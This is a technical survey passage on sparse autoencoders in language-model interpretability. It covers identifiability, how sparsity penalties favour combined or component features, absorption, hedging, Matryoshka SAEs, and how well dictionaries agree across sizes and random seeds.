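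The same problem arises with discrete features such as colour and shape. If half the objects are red and the rest blue, and half are square independently of colour, then colour and the product of colour and shape are also independent and equally balanced. The product records whether an object is "matched", meaning red and square or blue and not square. The data alone therefore cannot favour colour and shape over colour and the product. Uneven frequencies can distinguish the two pairs. When 70 per cent of objects are red and 70 per cent are square, 70 per cent of red objects are matched but only 30 per cent of blue ones are, so colour and the product are no longer independent. Uneven frequencies do not solve the problem for continuous variables.

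This result is consistent with the uniqueness theorems because it allows any process to turn the hidden variables into data, whereas the wedges come from weighted sums of a few directions. Locatello and colleagues point to the same contrast in independent component analysis, a family of methods for separating mixed signals. Independent signals that don't follow a bell curve can be recovered from a linear mixture, but generally not from a nonlinear one. Much of the certainty about "red" therefore comes from assuming that features are directions. Smith considers that assumption well supported for only some representations, and so can accept every theorem here and still doubt that it applies to a particular network.

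Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of images. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem ignores structure that real data may have, and that such structure may favour the right solution, so the researchers don't conclude that the task is hopeless.

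Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat results of both kinds as answers to the question of which models of how concepts produce activations would give the same data. They include models in which the link between concepts and activations is random. In one of their examples, a researcher observes two signals, u and v, equally often. Each signal might have its own concept. Alternatively, one concept might be present three-quarters of the time, producing u with probability 2/3 and v with probability 1/3, while a second concept, present the remaining quarter of the time, always produces v. Both accounts predict the same frequencies, so more data of the same kind could not decide between them. Yet they differ in what v indicates, since it always comes from the same concept in the first account and is equally likely to come from either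 concept in the second.

### Proofs about sparse autoencoders

Several recent papers apply these ideas to SAEs. *Position* (2025) argues that the field should prioritize features that recur across training runs. It adopts the two conditions from dictionary learning, that the strengths are varied enough and that the dictionary satisfies something like the spark condition. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) model each activation vector as a sum of a few features with non-negative strengths. Because a given set of activations can have several such descriptions, they add conditions under which the features are identifiable. They then prove that, on data drawn from their model, a training method that adjusts how easily each latent fires recovers all the features. The proof does not establish whether a language model's activations resemble such data.

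*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that an SAE with enough latents can fully recover the true features as they become extremely sparse, provided that their directions don't overlap positively. Extreme sparsity means that almost no input has more than one active feature. A factored code represents every coloured shape with two active features, however rare each colour and shape may be, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Combination features, with one active per object, fit the condition much better.

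*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) contains the closest match to the wedge argument. It calls an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and the same latent activations, apart from order and sign. Its first theorem shows that a stable dictionary isn't enough for identifiability. For example, if red plus square gives the same vector as blue plus circle, two runs could learn the same four latents, but one could encode that vector as red and square and the other as blue and circle.

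Their second theorem gives conditions under which both parts are nearly identifiable. Reconstruction must be good, and elements that occur together, or in two different inputs, must point in sufficiently different directions. Each element must sometimes be the only one that two inputs share, and any two elements must sometimes appear in separate inputs that share no elements. The strengths must also spread over a range of values. The grid satisfies the requirements on combinations, since a red square and a red circle share only red, but it satisfies the requirement on strengths only if colour and shape strengths vary separately.

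Nelson and colleagues tested this on synthetic activations with 768 dimensions, built from 4,096 known elements. When they matched the latents from two runs of a standard SAE, the sets of active latents overlapped by only 11 per cent. The overlap was 99.7 per cent for a version that allowed negative activations and computed them in several steps. The data were therefore enough to determine the answer, but the standard SAE had failed to find it. The comparison is somewhat unfair because many of the synthetic strengths were negative and the standard SAE's latents can only be positive.

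On activations from real models, the several-step version reconstructed better than the standard one, but its results were less consistent across training runs. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to reach the best solution. Alternatively, real activations may not meet the theorem's conditions. An SAE that learned the nine combinations in every run would also count as identifiable by their definition.

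### One feature or two

All these theorems assume that a feature has a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) allows features with several dimensions. One example is a circle on which the language model GPT-2 represents the days of the week. Under this wider definition, "coloured shape" could be one four-dimensional feature, with two dimensions for the differences between colours and two for the differences between shapes. Deciding whether it is really two features then requires a test.

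Engels and colleagues call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift of its space splits the coordinates into two parts that are either statistically independent, as they suggest latitude and longitude might be, or never active together, as with separate features for different breeds of dog. Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the researchers measure how close a feature comes. Their *separability index* is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations, meaning the number of bits that one part gives about the other. Their *mixture index* is the largest share of points that some projection places near zero. The days of the week scored 0.95 bits on the first index, which is high compared with typical groups of SAE latents, and 0.475 on the second, which is low, so the circle is a good candidate for a single feature.

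Take two equally common colours and two equally common shapes at the corners of a square, as in the flat arrangement. If colour and shape are independent, the separability index is 0 and the feature splits into colour and shape. Now suppose that a share q of the objects is "matched", meaning red squares or blue circles. The mutual information between colour and shape is then 1 − H(q), where

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

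The mutual information between colour and shape is 0.19 bits when 75 per cent of examples are matched and 0.53 bits when 90 per cent are. Correlation makes the two look more like one feature, although every vector is still an exact sum of a colour and a shape. Correlation does not affect the additivity test, which depends on which combinations occur and not on how often.

Strong correlation can also change which axes the index selects. After a rotation of 45 degrees, one axis separates red squares from blue circles and is zero for the other two objects, while the second separates red circles from blue squares and is zero for the first pair. The mutual information along these axes is H(q), which falls below 1 − H(q), the value for the colour and shape axes, once about 89 per cent of objects are matched. At 90 per cent, the lowest value is 0.47 bits, on axes that represent neither colour nor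 shape. No object is active on both rotated axes, so they also meet the second condition for a split, whatever the frequencies. The feature is therefore reducible even when colour and shape are correlated, but the definition doesn't determine which reduction is right.

The index also depends on the angle between the colour difference and the shape difference. If they are not at right angles, the points form a slanted parallelogram, which the rotations and shifts that Engels and colleagues allow can't straighten. The index then rises from 0 to 1 bit for noiseless points, even when colour and shape are fully independent. Superposition makes overlapping directions likely, so a high index may reflect crowding in the layer instead of a feature that cannot be divided. Engels and colleagues also intervened on the circles for days and months in two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and found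 evidence that the models use them to calculate with dates.

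## Which features a sparsity penalty selects

When the strengths of colour and shape vary separately, the data determine the component directions. But the sparsity term in the loss an SAE minimises can favour other directions.

### Six latents or nine

For three colours and three shapes at fixed strengths, the six component latents and the nine combination latents differ only in sparsity. Each object needs two active component latents or one active combination latent, so a penalty on L0 favours the combination latents.

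The L1 term also favours combination latents. Suppose the six component directions are orthogonal unit vectors, and each object contains its colour and its shape with the same strength A. A red square is then A·r + A·s, where r and s are the directions for "red" and "square". Separate "red" and "square" latents each have an activation of A, for a total L1 of 2A. A single "red square" latent has the unit direction (r + s)/√2, so its activation is √2·A, or about 1.41A. The combination latent therefore reduces the L1 by 29 per cent.

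This comparison requires dictionary directions of a fixed length. Otherwise an SAE could double every direction, halve every activation and get a lower L1 without changing its features. With the lengths fixed at 1, the L1 of an exact reconstruction is the length of a path from zero to the activation vector that moves only along dictionary directions. With the component latents, the path follows two sides of a square, and with the combination latent it follows the diagonal. No path is shorter than a straight line, so no dictionary can have a lower L1 than one with a latent for every object. The reduction in L1 grows with the number of properties. Ten components of size A at right angles have a total L1 of 10A, while a single latent for the whole combination has an L1 of √10·A, or about 3.2A.

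The SAE's simple encoder can compute such latents. For "red square", it adds the activation vector's components along red and square, subtracts those along the other two colours and the other two shapes, and divides by √2. The result is √2·A for a red square and 0 for a red circle or a blue square. For a blue circle it is negative, so the ReLU sets it to 0.

### Where component latents win

The combined code needs one latent for each of the nine combinations. If the SAE has only six latents, component latents can still reconstruct every object, but combination latents leave three objects without a latent of their own. Unless λ is large, the reconstruction error on those three outweighs the reduction in the sparsity penalty on the other six.

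A sparsity penalty can also select components when several are active at once. Some of the researchers who distinguish features of the activations from features of the model give an example with two sets of nine features, say nine colours and nine shapes, where an average input contains three from each set. A factored dictionary has 9 + 9 = 18 latents, of which 3 + 3 = 6 are active. A dictionary of pairs has 9 × 9 = 81 latents, and if each one fires whenever its colour and shape are both present, 3 × 3 = 9 are active. The factored dictionary therefore has the lower L0. With m colours and n shapes present, the factored dictionary has m + n active latents and the dictionary of pairs has m × n, so the dictionary of pairs has the lower L0 whenever m or n is 1, as when the input is a single coloured shape.

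The count of nine assumes that every pair present activates its latent. Three pair latents would be enough to rebuild the vector, since each supplies one colour and one shape, but a simple encoder would respond equally to all nine pairs. The example also depends on measuring sparsity by L0. If each input contains exactly three colours and three shapes of strength A, the six component latents have an L1 of 6A. The nine pair latents can rebuild the same vector with activations of √2·A/3 each, for an L1 of about 4.2A. An L1 penalty would therefore still favour the pairs if the SAE had room for all 81 pair latents.

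Components that mostly occur alone are easier to find. In a test in *A is for Absorption* (2024), one feature was present on 25 per cent of inputs and three others on 5 per cent each, all independently. An SAE with four latents recovered all four features perfectly. The common feature appeared without any of the others about 86 per cent of the time, so a latent for a pair would have been little use. When one of the rarer features could occur only together with the common one, its latent also took on the common feature's direction, and the common feature's own latent stayed off whenever the rarer feature was present. This is called *feature absorption*. Coloured shapes are even less independent, since every colour comes with a shape.

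### A rare feature without a latent

Demian Till argued in February 2024 that an SAE may miss some features altogether. Suppose that a layer has three features and the SAE has three latents. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together in roughly fixed proportions, while feature 3 is rare. The SAE may learn one latent for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone and one for both together, rather than the ideal of one latent for each feature. It can then represent the common pair with only one active latent, but it has no latent for feature 3.

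Suppose the three directions are at right angles, all strengths equal 1, and feature 3 occurs only by itself. The pair latent then reduces the penalty by (2 − √2)λ, or about 0.59λ, each time features 1 and 2 occur together. Each time feature 3 occurs, the squared error rises by 1, but the penalty falls by λ because no latent is active. If the pair is 20 times as common as feature 3, this exchange lowers the loss once λ exceeds about 0.08, ignoring the slight shrinkage of activations that an L1 penalty causes.

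A smaller λ would protect the rare feature, but it would also weaken the pressure towards sparse latents, and without that pressure the latents can mix features arbitrarily. Till doubted that any value of λ avoids both problems, because Anthropic's researchers had tried several and still found feature splitting everywhere.

Till agreed that a wider dictionary would solve this if features 1 and 2 always occurred in the same proportions, since a fourth latent could then represent feature 3. If the proportions vary, the SAE can instead use the extra latents for more mixtures of features 1 and 2, one for each common ratio. Even if a dictionary were wide enough to include every feature, the features would be hard to find among mixtures with only slightly different interpretations. In the discussion, one person suggested that too much splitting is better than too little, because researchers can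 still trace circuits through latents that are too narrow. Till replied that this doesn't help with rare features that have no latent, not even as part of a combination.

Till also used the argument to reinterpret the latents that Bricken and colleagues found for "the" in different kinds of text. A latent for "the" in topology might be the sum of a direction for "the" and a direction for topology. Such latents would point in similar directions because they all include the direction for "the", and a wider SAE would have room for more subjects. To test this, Till proposed training a second SAE with a penalty on similar directions, then checking whether the first SAE's combined directions were roughly sums of the second SAE's directions.

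### Two colours and two shapes in a plane

Anders and colleagues tested Till's concern in 2024, using Anthropic's toy network and data with two sets of two features, which we can call red and blue, and square and circle. Each input contained one colour and one shape, with strengths between 0 and 1, and all four combinations were equally common. The network compressed these inputs into two dimensions, with red opposite blue on one axis and square opposite circle on another at right angles to it. They then trained SAEs on these two-dimensional activations, with five runs for each combination of learning rate and λ.

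In one version of the data, colour and shape always had the same strength. The SAEs mostly learned the diagonals between the axes, which represent combinations such as "red square". At one typical setting, only one of the five runs found any component. In another version, the two strengths were independent, and the SAEs learned the diagonals even more cleanly. Some runs with a high learning rate and a low λ found the components, but other runs reached a lower loss with combinations.

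Critics in the comments objected that the data favoured the diagonals. When the strengths are equal, every activation vector lies on one of the two diagonals of a square, and none lies on the colour axis or the shape axis. One critic repeated the L1 calculation and got 2A for the components and √2·A for the diagonals. Another argued that the experimenters had chosen the original axes and that the SAE's training data contained no trace of them. On this view, an SAE that found four suitable directions had succeeded.

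The first author agreed that the real features in the equal-strength data were not the intended ones, and regretted not starting with independent strengths. But the author still thought the results showed a failure, because researchers want SAEs to recover the features a network was given. A month later, the author also doubted that two sets of mutually exclusive features were the best way to study the problem.

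When the colour and shape strengths are independent, the data are spread evenly over a square. Such data vary equally in every direction and have no principal directions, so one critic went too far in saying that the diagonals are the principal directions. The sides of the square run parallel to the colour and shape axes, and independent component analysis could use them to find those axes. The L1 penalty still favours the diagonals. For a colour strength a and a shape strength b, the component latents have an L1 of a + b, which averages 1, while the diagonal latents have an L1 of √2 times the larger strength, which averages 0.94.

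The diagonals also don't always represent an object with a single active latent. If a red square's colour component is larger than its shape component, its vector lies between the "red square" and "red circle" diagonals, and both latents are active. In this case, the penalty selected the wrong directions even though the data was sufficient to identify the right ones.

Anders and colleagues also tried data in which 75 per cent of the inputs contained only one feature. If the network arranges the features as before, the components now have an average L1 of about 0.63, compared with 0.77 for the diagonals, so the components give a lower loss. The SAEs found the components more often than before but still often missed them, and changing the learning rate or λ had no consistent effect. Till had noticed a similar problem with the equal-strength data, where many SAEs missed the diagonals that would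 have minimised their loss, and suggested that such small SAEs might easily get stuck.

### Penalties on similar latents

Till proposed adding a penalty on the cosine similarity between dictionary directions. Anders and colleagues tried two versions, and neither helped, because such a penalty can't distinguish the dictionary of components from the dictionary of diagonals. The four component directions are either opposite or at right angles to one another, and so are the four diagonals, so both dictionaries have the same cosine similarities.

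When three colours and three shapes all have directions at right angles, a penalty on the cosine similarity between latents' directions can favour separate colour and shape features over composed ones. The directions for "red square" and "red circle" have a cosine similarity of 0.5, while those for "red" and "square" have 0. An early trial on a one-layer language model suggested that the penalty makes reconstruction only slightly worse, since the score fell from 0.846 to 0.828 at about the same L0. The trial doesn't show that the resulting latents were closer to the true features, because the true features weren't known.

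OrtSAE (2025) develops the idea by penalising high cosine similarity between latents within blocks of the dictionary. *MetaSAEs* (2026) instead penalises a latent if a few directions from a second dictionary can rebuild its direction. The second dictionary belongs to a meta-SAE, which trains on the first SAE's directions instead of activations. For coloured shapes, two of the six component directions could rebuild each of the nine combination directions, so the penalty would apply to every combination latent. *C²R* (2026) describes a penalty that depends on the activation strength of similar latents, partly to protect rare features, and reports further improvement when this penalty is combined with OrtSAE.

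These penalties make the SAE favour components, regardless of how the network uses them. Components would be the wrong choice for a network like the pricer, which computes with pairs.

### Nested dictionaries

Another remedy uses the fact that components need fewer latents than combinations. *Matryoshka SAEs* contain several dictionaries of increasing size, each of which includes the smaller ones, and the loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all of them. Suppose the objects have three colours and three shapes, and the smallest dictionary has six latents. Six components can reconstruct every object exactly and six combinations can't, so the components should take those six places. If the smallest dictionary had nine latents, it would have room for all the combinations, and the pressure to learn components would disappear. The method therefore depends on dictionary sizes that a researcher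 has to choose without knowing the number of features.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tested Matryoshka SAEs on a tree of 20 known features, where a narrow feature occurred only with a broader one. A standard SAE's latents for broad features switched off when narrower features were present. The Matryoshka SAE kept them on and recovered nearly all the correct directions. The experiment tests absorption but not the case of coloured shapes, where neither "red" nor "square" implies the other.

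The researchers then trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. They measured how often a latent for words beginning with a given letter failed to fire because a narrower latent fired instead. At an average L0 of 40, this rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs. The Matryoshka SAEs explained slightly less variance, 70 per cent instead of 72, and took about 50 per cent longer to train. Their latents also had less similar directions, which Bussmann and colleagues interpret as less composition. Component latents would produce this result, but other changes to the dictionary could too, and nobody knows the language model's true features.

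Small inner dictionaries create a different problem, as Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging*. If an SAE has too few latents for two correlated features, it can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing some of one into the latent for the other. For example, if most red objects were square, a "red" latent in a narrow dictionary would lean towards "square". In the paper's simplest case, one feature is present on 25 per cent of inputs, and a second accompanies it on a fifth of those. An SAE with a single latent learns a direction that mixes the two, with about a quarter as much cosine similarity to the second feature as to the first. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help, because the mixing doesn't make the latent fire any more often.

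Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. The two effects push a broad feature's latent in opposite directions, so Chanin and colleagues tried to balance them by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a toy example with one broad feature and three narrow ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave a nearly perfect result, but they show that a single weight can't always balance every feature. On Gemma-2-2B, giving each dictionary about three-quarters of the weight of the next larger one improved several scores, but absorption and hedging remained.

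Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran a larger synthetic test in *SynthSAEBench*. They built 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 known features, with hierarchies and correlations among them, and compared five types of SAE with 4,096 latents each. Matryoshka SAEs matched the features best, with an F1 score of about 0.88. This score is 1 when each latent fires on exactly the inputs that contain its feature. Linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was present in the activations. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations best but matched the features poorly.

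Every feature in this data is a direction by construction, so a wrong theory of how networks represent features can't explain the failures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute them to the SAEs and their training. But part of the difficulty was deliberate, because the SAEs had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, too few for each feature to have its own. In a different synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, the SAEs had as many latents as there were features, and Matryoshka SAEs still recovered almost none of the features.

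### The right number of active latents

*Sparse but Wrong* argues that an incorrect L0 produces incorrect features, although researchers usually treat L0 as a trade-off between sparsity and accurate reconstruction. One test used five orthogonal features, one of which tended to occur with each of the other four. On average, two features were active at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. Another SAE, with an L0 of 1.8, started at the correct solution, but training moved it away. Its latents for the other four features each took on part of the feature that correlated with them all. When the correlations were negative, these latents took on a negative amount of that feature instead.

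A larger test had 50 features, with an average of 11 active. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. At an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features but many were still correct, while at an L0 of 5 every latent mixed features. The researchers also limited the correct dictionary to five active latents. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the incorrect dictionary the SAE learned at an L0 of 5. A researcher who compared the two by reconstruction at equal sparsity would therefore reject the correct one.

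Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, but a proposed score based on the dictionary may help estimate it. When latents represent single features, most of their directions should have almost no overlap with a typical activation vector. Latents that mix features overlap with many more inputs. The score is the overlap found well down the list when overlaps are ranked from largest to smallest. In the 50-feature test, it was lowest at the true L0 of 11. For SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and the SAEs were best at detecting known properties near that point. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100. However, there may be no single best value, because at an L0 of 750 some latents in Gemma-2-2B seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed.

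Peng and colleagues also connect feature splitting with too low an L0. In their SAE with 512 latents, a latent for words beginning with "a" caught 96 per cent of the test words beginning with "ab". With 2,048 latents it caught only 24 per cent, because another latent combined "ab" with a smaller amount of "a". They compare such mixtures to molecules made of atomic features, using latents from their largest SAE as stand-ins for the atoms. The broad latent recovered in their larger SAEs, which also had a higher L0. When they gave the smaller SAEs the same L0 as the largest, the broad latent no longer faded at intermediate sizes. This suggests that the splitting came mainly from the sparsity limit rather than the width of the dictionary.

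For coloured shapes, the correct L0 depends on which features one counts: 2 for components and 1 for combinations. An SAE with nine latents and a limit of two could use either code without error, but the overlap score can distinguish them. If the component directions are at right angles, a red square overlaps with two of the six component latents and with five of the nine combination latents (its own and the four that share its colour or its shape). When each set of latents is ranked by overlap, the value halfway down is zero for the components and A/√2 for the combinations, so the components score better. They would also score better for the pricer, because the score uses only the dictionary and the activations.

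## Whether dictionaries trained on real models agree

SAE dictionaries trained on the same real language model agree only partly, even when they differ only in size or in the random weights that training starts from. Neither difference changes the model, so if the model has a canonical set of features and SAEs find it, the dictionaries should agree, except that small ones would lack the rarer features.

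One explanation is that no canonical set exists. Several dictionaries would then describe the activations equally well, just as a round cloud of points has no preferred axes, and each training run would find one of these dictionaries. Another is that a canonical set exists but the method misses it because another dictionary has a lower loss. For example, if the sparsity penalty favours "red square" over "red" and "square", all runs could agree on the wrong features, and changing the dictionary size or L0 would change those features. A third is that training is unstable. The right dictionary would then have the lowest loss, but each run would get stuck at a different imperfect solution, and better training should bring the runs closer together. Different latents in the same dictionary may have different explanations.

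### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. They also compared two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. They used a method called *stitching*, in which they copied a latent from a large SAE into a small one and measured how the reconstruction error changed. If the small SAE has no "red" latent, the copy supplies the missing part of the vector and the error falls. If it already has one, the reconstruction contains red twice and the error rises.

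Trying every combination of latents would take far too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted the larger SAE's latents by cosine similarity. They called a latent *novel* if its direction had a similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE, and a *reconstruction latent* otherwise. With the two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries, adding novel latents to the smaller one tended to reduce the error, while adding reconstruction latents tended to increase it. For the Gemma SAEs, they used a threshold of 0.4. They chose both values after exploring the data, so there is no fixed similarity at which two latents become the same feature.

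Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest directions in the smallest dictionary have a similarity of about 0.3. When this latent is active, the smallest SAE's squared error is 0.59 higher than on other inputs, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger SAE. The 657 latents showed a similar pattern on average.

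A reconstruction latent has to replace its counterparts rather than be added alongside them. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents whose similarity was above the threshold and swapped each connected group as a whole. For coloured shapes with component directions at right angles, the "red square" direction has a similarity of 1/√2, or 0.71, with both "red" and "square", which is just above the threshold. The resulting links connect all six components and all nine combinations into one group. Swapping this group removes six latents and adds nine, and the number of active latents per object falls from two to one. In the GPT-2 SAEs, swapping groups also lowered L0 on average, while adding novel latents raised it. Both steps reduced the error on average, and the researchers alternated them to move gradually from 768 latents to 12,288.

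Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary. In ordinary feature splitting, each narrow latent comes from a single broad one, so these latents look more like combinations, which a sparsity penalty can favour. Some novel latents may also be combinations that fall below the similarity threshold. A combination of three equal components at right angles has a similarity of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even if the smaller dictionary had all three. The changes in error are therefore better evidence of missing information than the number of novel latents.

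That evidence shows that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. This doesn't count against a canonical set, because a dictionary with 768 latents would probably miss many rare features even if such a set existed. But none of the larger dictionaries was clearly complete either. The squared error fell from 2.72 for the smallest dictionary to 1.21 for the second largest, and doubling the size once more reduced it to 1.14.

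### Taking "Einstein" apart

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a meta-SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of the second-largest GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, about four of which were active on average for each direction.

In the GPT-2 dictionary, the direction of the latent for Albert Einstein activated meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system combined mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To check such descriptions, the researchers showed the language model GPT-4o-mini the explanations of a latent's active meta-latents and asked it to choose the latent's own explanation from five options. It chose correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 per cent for random guesses.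 The descriptions are therefore informative, but the test is fairly easy because the four wrong options came from random latents, so "scientist" alone might be enough to pick out Einstein.

The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. Many latents in the large dictionary are therefore partly combinations of latents that appear separately in a smaller dictionary.

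However, the meta-SAE explained only 55.47 per cent of the variance in the directions. This is far more than chance would produce. The best four of 2,304 random directions would explain about 5 per cent of a random direction in GPT-2's 768-dimensional layer, although a trained dictionary would do somewhat better. But almost 45 per cent of the variance remains unexplained, and none would if the directions were exact combinations of the meta-latents. Part of the remainder may be whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, such as Max Planck. If so, the latent contains a feature for Einstein himself as well as the broader ones, as Peng and colleagues' atomic theory allows. The remainder could also consist of components that a larger meta-SAE would find, or of errors in the original direction.

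The result shows that many latents are not atomic, but the language model could still have an atomic feature for Einstein. The meta-latents may not be atomic either, since they come from another SAE whose size and sparsity the researchers had to choose. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete set of atomic features, but they are uncertain whether such a set exists. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries. If a canonical set exists and the sparsity penalty makes SAEs miss it, we would expect the combinations found in larger dictionaries, but these combinations are also compatible with there being no such set.

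### Dictionaries from different random seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs that differed only in their *random seed*, the number that determines an SAE's initial weights. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. Because the order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, they computed the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. For two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

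Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Shared latents were easier to explain on average, but some unshared ones were also clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the latent it was paired with in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A single training run can therefore miss features that people would find meaningful.

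Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to a loss function with many local optima, which are solutions that no small change can improve. Longer training increased the overlap, as one would expect if training is part of the problem, but larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a universal list of the features a model uses.

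Agreement also depended on the type of SAE, and was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active on each input. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had already reported that training was robust to a change of seed, even though the seed affected the choice of training text as well as the initial weights. Paulo and Belrose cite it, together with the work of Leask and colleagues, as evidence that over 90 per cent of latents can match between seeds in smaller dictionaries trained on GPT-2. This makes the stitching results more convincing, because if seeds change fewer than a tenth of the latents in such SAEs, they can't explain why 43 per cent of the latents in the second-smallest dictionary had no match in the smallest.

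### How much agreement is possible

The strongest reply to Paulo and Belrose comes from *Position*, a 2025 paper that urges researchers to prioritise features that recur across training runs. It reports a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia 160M. This score is the average absolute cosine similarity between paired latents from two dictionaries. It can't be compared directly with the 42 per cent above, because an average of 0.80 could mean that four-fifths of the latents are identical and the rest are at right angles, or that every latent points about 37 degrees away from its partner. For these SAEs, about 83 per cent of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58.

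The conditions also favoured agreement. For each type of SAE, the researchers chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, and their dictionaries were half the size of those that Paulo and Belrose used on the same language model. Still, the result shows that careful training can produce considerable agreement. The average similarity between paired latents was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most common. Pairs with more similar directions also had more similar meanings. A language model rated how closely the explanations of paired latents matched on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average was 8.3 for the most similar directions and 1.7 for the least similar.

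*Position* and Paulo and Belrose disagree about which SAEs are more consistent. *Position* found that TopK SAEs scored higher than SAEs with an L1 penalty, which had many latents that rarely fired and matched poorly. A larger comparison on GPT-2 supports Paulo and Belrose. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each, changing only the initial weights. On average, a latent in one SAE had a match, defined as a decoder similarity of at least 0.7, in about 75 per cent of the other 95. Most latents were near one of the extremes: 52 per cent reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs, which the researchers call stable, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent, which they call unstable.

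At a similar L0, SAEs with an L1 penalty had far fewer unstable latents than the TopK SAEs. Only 0.3 per cent of their latents were unstable and 81 per cent were stable, but they explained 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for the TopK SAEs. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn an activation threshold for each latent, came closer to combining few unstable latents with high explained variance. One version explained 90 per cent of the variance with about 4 per cent of its latents unstable. A TopK SAE with a slightly lower L0 explained as much, but 12 per cent of its latents were unstable.

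The unstable latents mattered less than their number suggests. They fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and more of them responded to fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to compensate for the difference in frequency, but removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the language model's predictions. Most of the latents that strongly influence a prediction may therefore recur. A complete list of features would still need to include the unstable ones, because a rare feature may be important for safety.

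Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents at first, but it levelled off at about 8 per cent after ten billion tokens, so too little training can't be the whole explanation. Local optima remain a possible explanation, since an SAE stuck in one won't leave it just because training continues.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more stable dictionary. They collected the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, built a new SAE from the 16,384 that recurred most often, and trained it briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, so an accurate dictionary can consist mostly of recurring latents, though they had to train several SAEs to find them. When they trained the new SAE for longer, some latents became less stable again, which suggests that unstable directions can still help with reconstruction.

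### Scores that random dictionaries can match

Researchers usually train one SAE and judge it by standard scores. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an SAE needs to learn meaningful directions to score well. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions. The first kept its decoder directions fixed at random values, and the second kept its encoder fixed at random values. The third could change its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

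The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. The probing score measures how accurately a single latent predicts a property such as the sentiment or language of a text. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
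|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random values | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every score. The baseline with fixed decoder directions comes closest on probing but does much worse on editing. The baseline that can move its decoder directions a little is best on editing. Its latents scored 0.88 for how easily a language model could explain them, compared with 0.90 for those of a fully trained SAE. Only about 30 per cent of the latents with a random encoder scored above 0.7.

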